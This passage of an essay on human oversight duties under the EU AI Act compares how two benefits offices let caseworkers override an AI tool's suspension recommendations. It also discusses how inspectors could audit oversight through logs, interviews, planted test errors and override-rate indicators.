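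A caseworker in the weak office handles 60 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her seven and a half minutes for each. Suppose nine of the 60 recommendations look wrong to her. Each override takes an extra 15 minutes because she has to write the justification and chase the team leader, so overriding all nine would take 135 extra minutes, enough time for 18 other claims. Her agreement rate would also be 85%, below the target. She can avoid both problems by letting some of the nine suspensions go ahead, but the claimants may then be unable to pay their rent.

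On the formal reading, Article 26(2) requires only the right and the means to depart, so the weak office has a reasonable case. The job description gives the caseworker the right, the software has a button, and neither the agreement target nor the warnings take either away. The approval rule is harder to defend, because she can only ask to depart. The office could reply that the team leader is the real overseer, but then it should have assigned oversight to the team leader, who would need the competence, training and time to read the files. The workload is also a problem, because Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" on any reading of "authority", and seven and a half minutes may be too little for a decision to stop someone's housing benefit.

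Under the limited version of the substantive reading, which forbids a deployer from penalising departures as such, the agreement target is the clearest breach. If she overrides the tool seven times in a day of 60 claims, she falls below the 90% target, even if the seventh override is right. The warnings are also hard to justify, because the office treats judgements of the same quality differently depending on whether she agreed with the tool. The 150-word requirement might be acceptable on its own, since departing may take some effort, but it is much less acceptable alongside a target of 60 claims a day.

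The stronger office would probably meet the authority requirement on both readings. A team leader can still read a file and replace the caseworker's decision, or talk to her about a series of poor ones. But the arrangement does not guarantee good decisions, because caseworkers may still trust the score too much. It is also expensive, because with half as many claims per caseworker, the office needs twice as many caseworkers for the same number of flagged claims, unless it raises the score at which the tool recommends a suspension.

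### How an inspector could tell them apart

The weak office could easily copy the stronger office's job description and policy without changing how it works. An inspector should therefore start with documents the office wrote for other purposes, such as appraisal forms, team targets, warnings to staff and emails about the tool. A manager who writes an oversight policy knows that an authority may read it, but he is less likely to think of that when he emails his team about how often they agree with the tool.

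It also matters when a deployer wrote its explanation. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that if auditors rely on explanations written after the fact, a deployer can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one. If the benefits office explains its approval rule only after the inspector asks, she should give that explanation less weight than the Article 27 assessment, which the office had to write before it used the tool.

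Interviews can reveal unwritten rules. It is better for an inspector to ask a caseworker about the last recommendation she thought was wrong, what she did about it and what happened next than to ask whether she feels free to override, which will often produce the answer her manager would like. The inspector can then ask the team leader the same questions. The Californian nurse and her hospital gave opposite accounts of whether she could ignore a sepsis alert, and a mismatch like that would suggest a lack of training or support, even if the manager has described the rule correctly. In a team of four, however, a manager may easily guess who said what, so the inspector should interview everyone and avoid reporting details that identify one person.

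Logs are harder to stage than interview answers. Suppose a caseworker in the weak office handles 1,200 recommendations a month, so the 90% target allows her 120 departures. In the first three weeks she departs from 108 of 900, or 12%. In the last week she departs from 12 of 300, or 4%, which brings her to exactly 120. The tool is unlikely to have become that much more accurate in the last week. One such month could be a coincidence, but if several caseworkers show the same pattern month after month, they are probably rationing their departures. Six months of logs are enough to check for this pattern, which should not appear in the stronger office.

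The inspector can also compare how long suspensions and continued payments take, how often the team leader refuses approval, and whether she answers before the midnight deadline. To judge a particular decision, the inspector needs to know more than that someone overrode the system. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion post on a European Commission platform, describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation may be unable to show what information the clinician had, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether the clinician could have intervened then. Deployers should arrange for these records when they buy the system. DLA Piper suggests asking the provider whether the buyer can reconstruct how a decision was reached, and settling in advance who can pause the system and how quickly.

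### Testing with planted errors

Documents, interviews and logs show the conditions under which people work, but not whether they catch errors. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to test compliance with the Act's oversight requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had adequate training. This is cheap, but an office can pass even if its oversight is ineffective. Alternatively, researchers can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. This gives evidence of whether oversight works, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after the next software update.

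Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing people only where the checklist does not give a clear answer. That seems right for the benefits offices. An authority can establish that a 90% agreement target exists without an experiment, but it may need one if the documents look good, the caseworkers say little, and the office hardly ever departs from the tool's outputs. The proposal comes from a position paper and is not a tried method, and Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests.

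Official guidance differs on where to plant errors. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this does not affect individuals or impair operators' performance. It gives the example of airport software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she found them. Similarly, a benefits office could put invented claims in the normal queue, with no real claimant and no link to the payment system.

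This difference matters a great deal for authority because a test environment has no agreement target and no team leader waiting for an explanation. A caseworker may therefore correct errors there that she would let stand in her ordinary work. The test measures her competence but provides little evidence of whether she is free to use it on the job.

An authority could learn more by doing both. Suppose the caseworkers correct 45 of 50 planted errors in the test environment, but only 25 of 50 similar ones in the live queue. They can evidently recognise such errors, so something about the working day keeps them from correcting many of them. It could be fear, but it could also be haste or the extra care people take when they know they are being tested. The inspector can ask them in confidence which of the 25 missed errors they had noticed. If they noticed 20 and let them stand, more training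 is not the remedy. If they noticed none, the first thing to examine is the seven and a half minutes.

Both samples need to be large enough, because the difference between nine corrections out of ten in the test and seven out of ten in the queue could easily be chance. Some of the invented claims should also come with correct recommendations, or a caseworker could score perfectly by overriding everything. The office would have to tell staff in advance that it runs such tests and promise not to discipline anyone over individual results, or the tests will give staff one more thing to fear. It is unclear whether the duty to cooperate under Article 26(12) would oblige an unwilling office to let an authority plant claims in its live queue.

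### When a count of overrides becomes a target

The EDPS checklist gives override frequency as an example of a performance indicator for oversight and recommends regular reports to management. DLA Piper regards this focus on measurement as one of the checklist's main strengths. Neither proposes a target for overrides, but managers can easily turn a regularly reported figure into one. In Allegheny County, some call screeners sensed from monthly meetings about overrides that there was a limit, although nobody had set one.

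A maximum override rate would recreate the weak office's agreement target. A minimum could be just as harmful, although it might look like a safeguard against rubber-stamping. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 recommendations and the office requires caseworkers to override at least 10%. Even if they find all 20 errors, they must also override 80 correct recommendations. They would probably choose cases where an override attracts little attention, so the office would report more active oversight while its decisions got worse.

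An authority could create the same pressure if it treated every low override rate as suspicious, because deployers would soon learn which rate avoids an inspection and manage their staff to reach it. The rate is more useful as a reason to ask questions, particularly when it changes suddenly or differs sharply between teams that handle similar claims.

A benefits office that wants a regular indicator could instead report how many planted errors its caseworkers correct and how many sound recommendations they accept. Nobody can improve both figures just by overriding more or less often. The office could add the share of suspensions that claimants successfully appeal, although many people who wrongly lose a benefit will never appeal. It should report these figures for the office as a whole, at least at first. A manager who sees a monthly ranking of named caseworkers will find it hard to ignore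 in their appraisals, and the caseworkers will know he has seen it.
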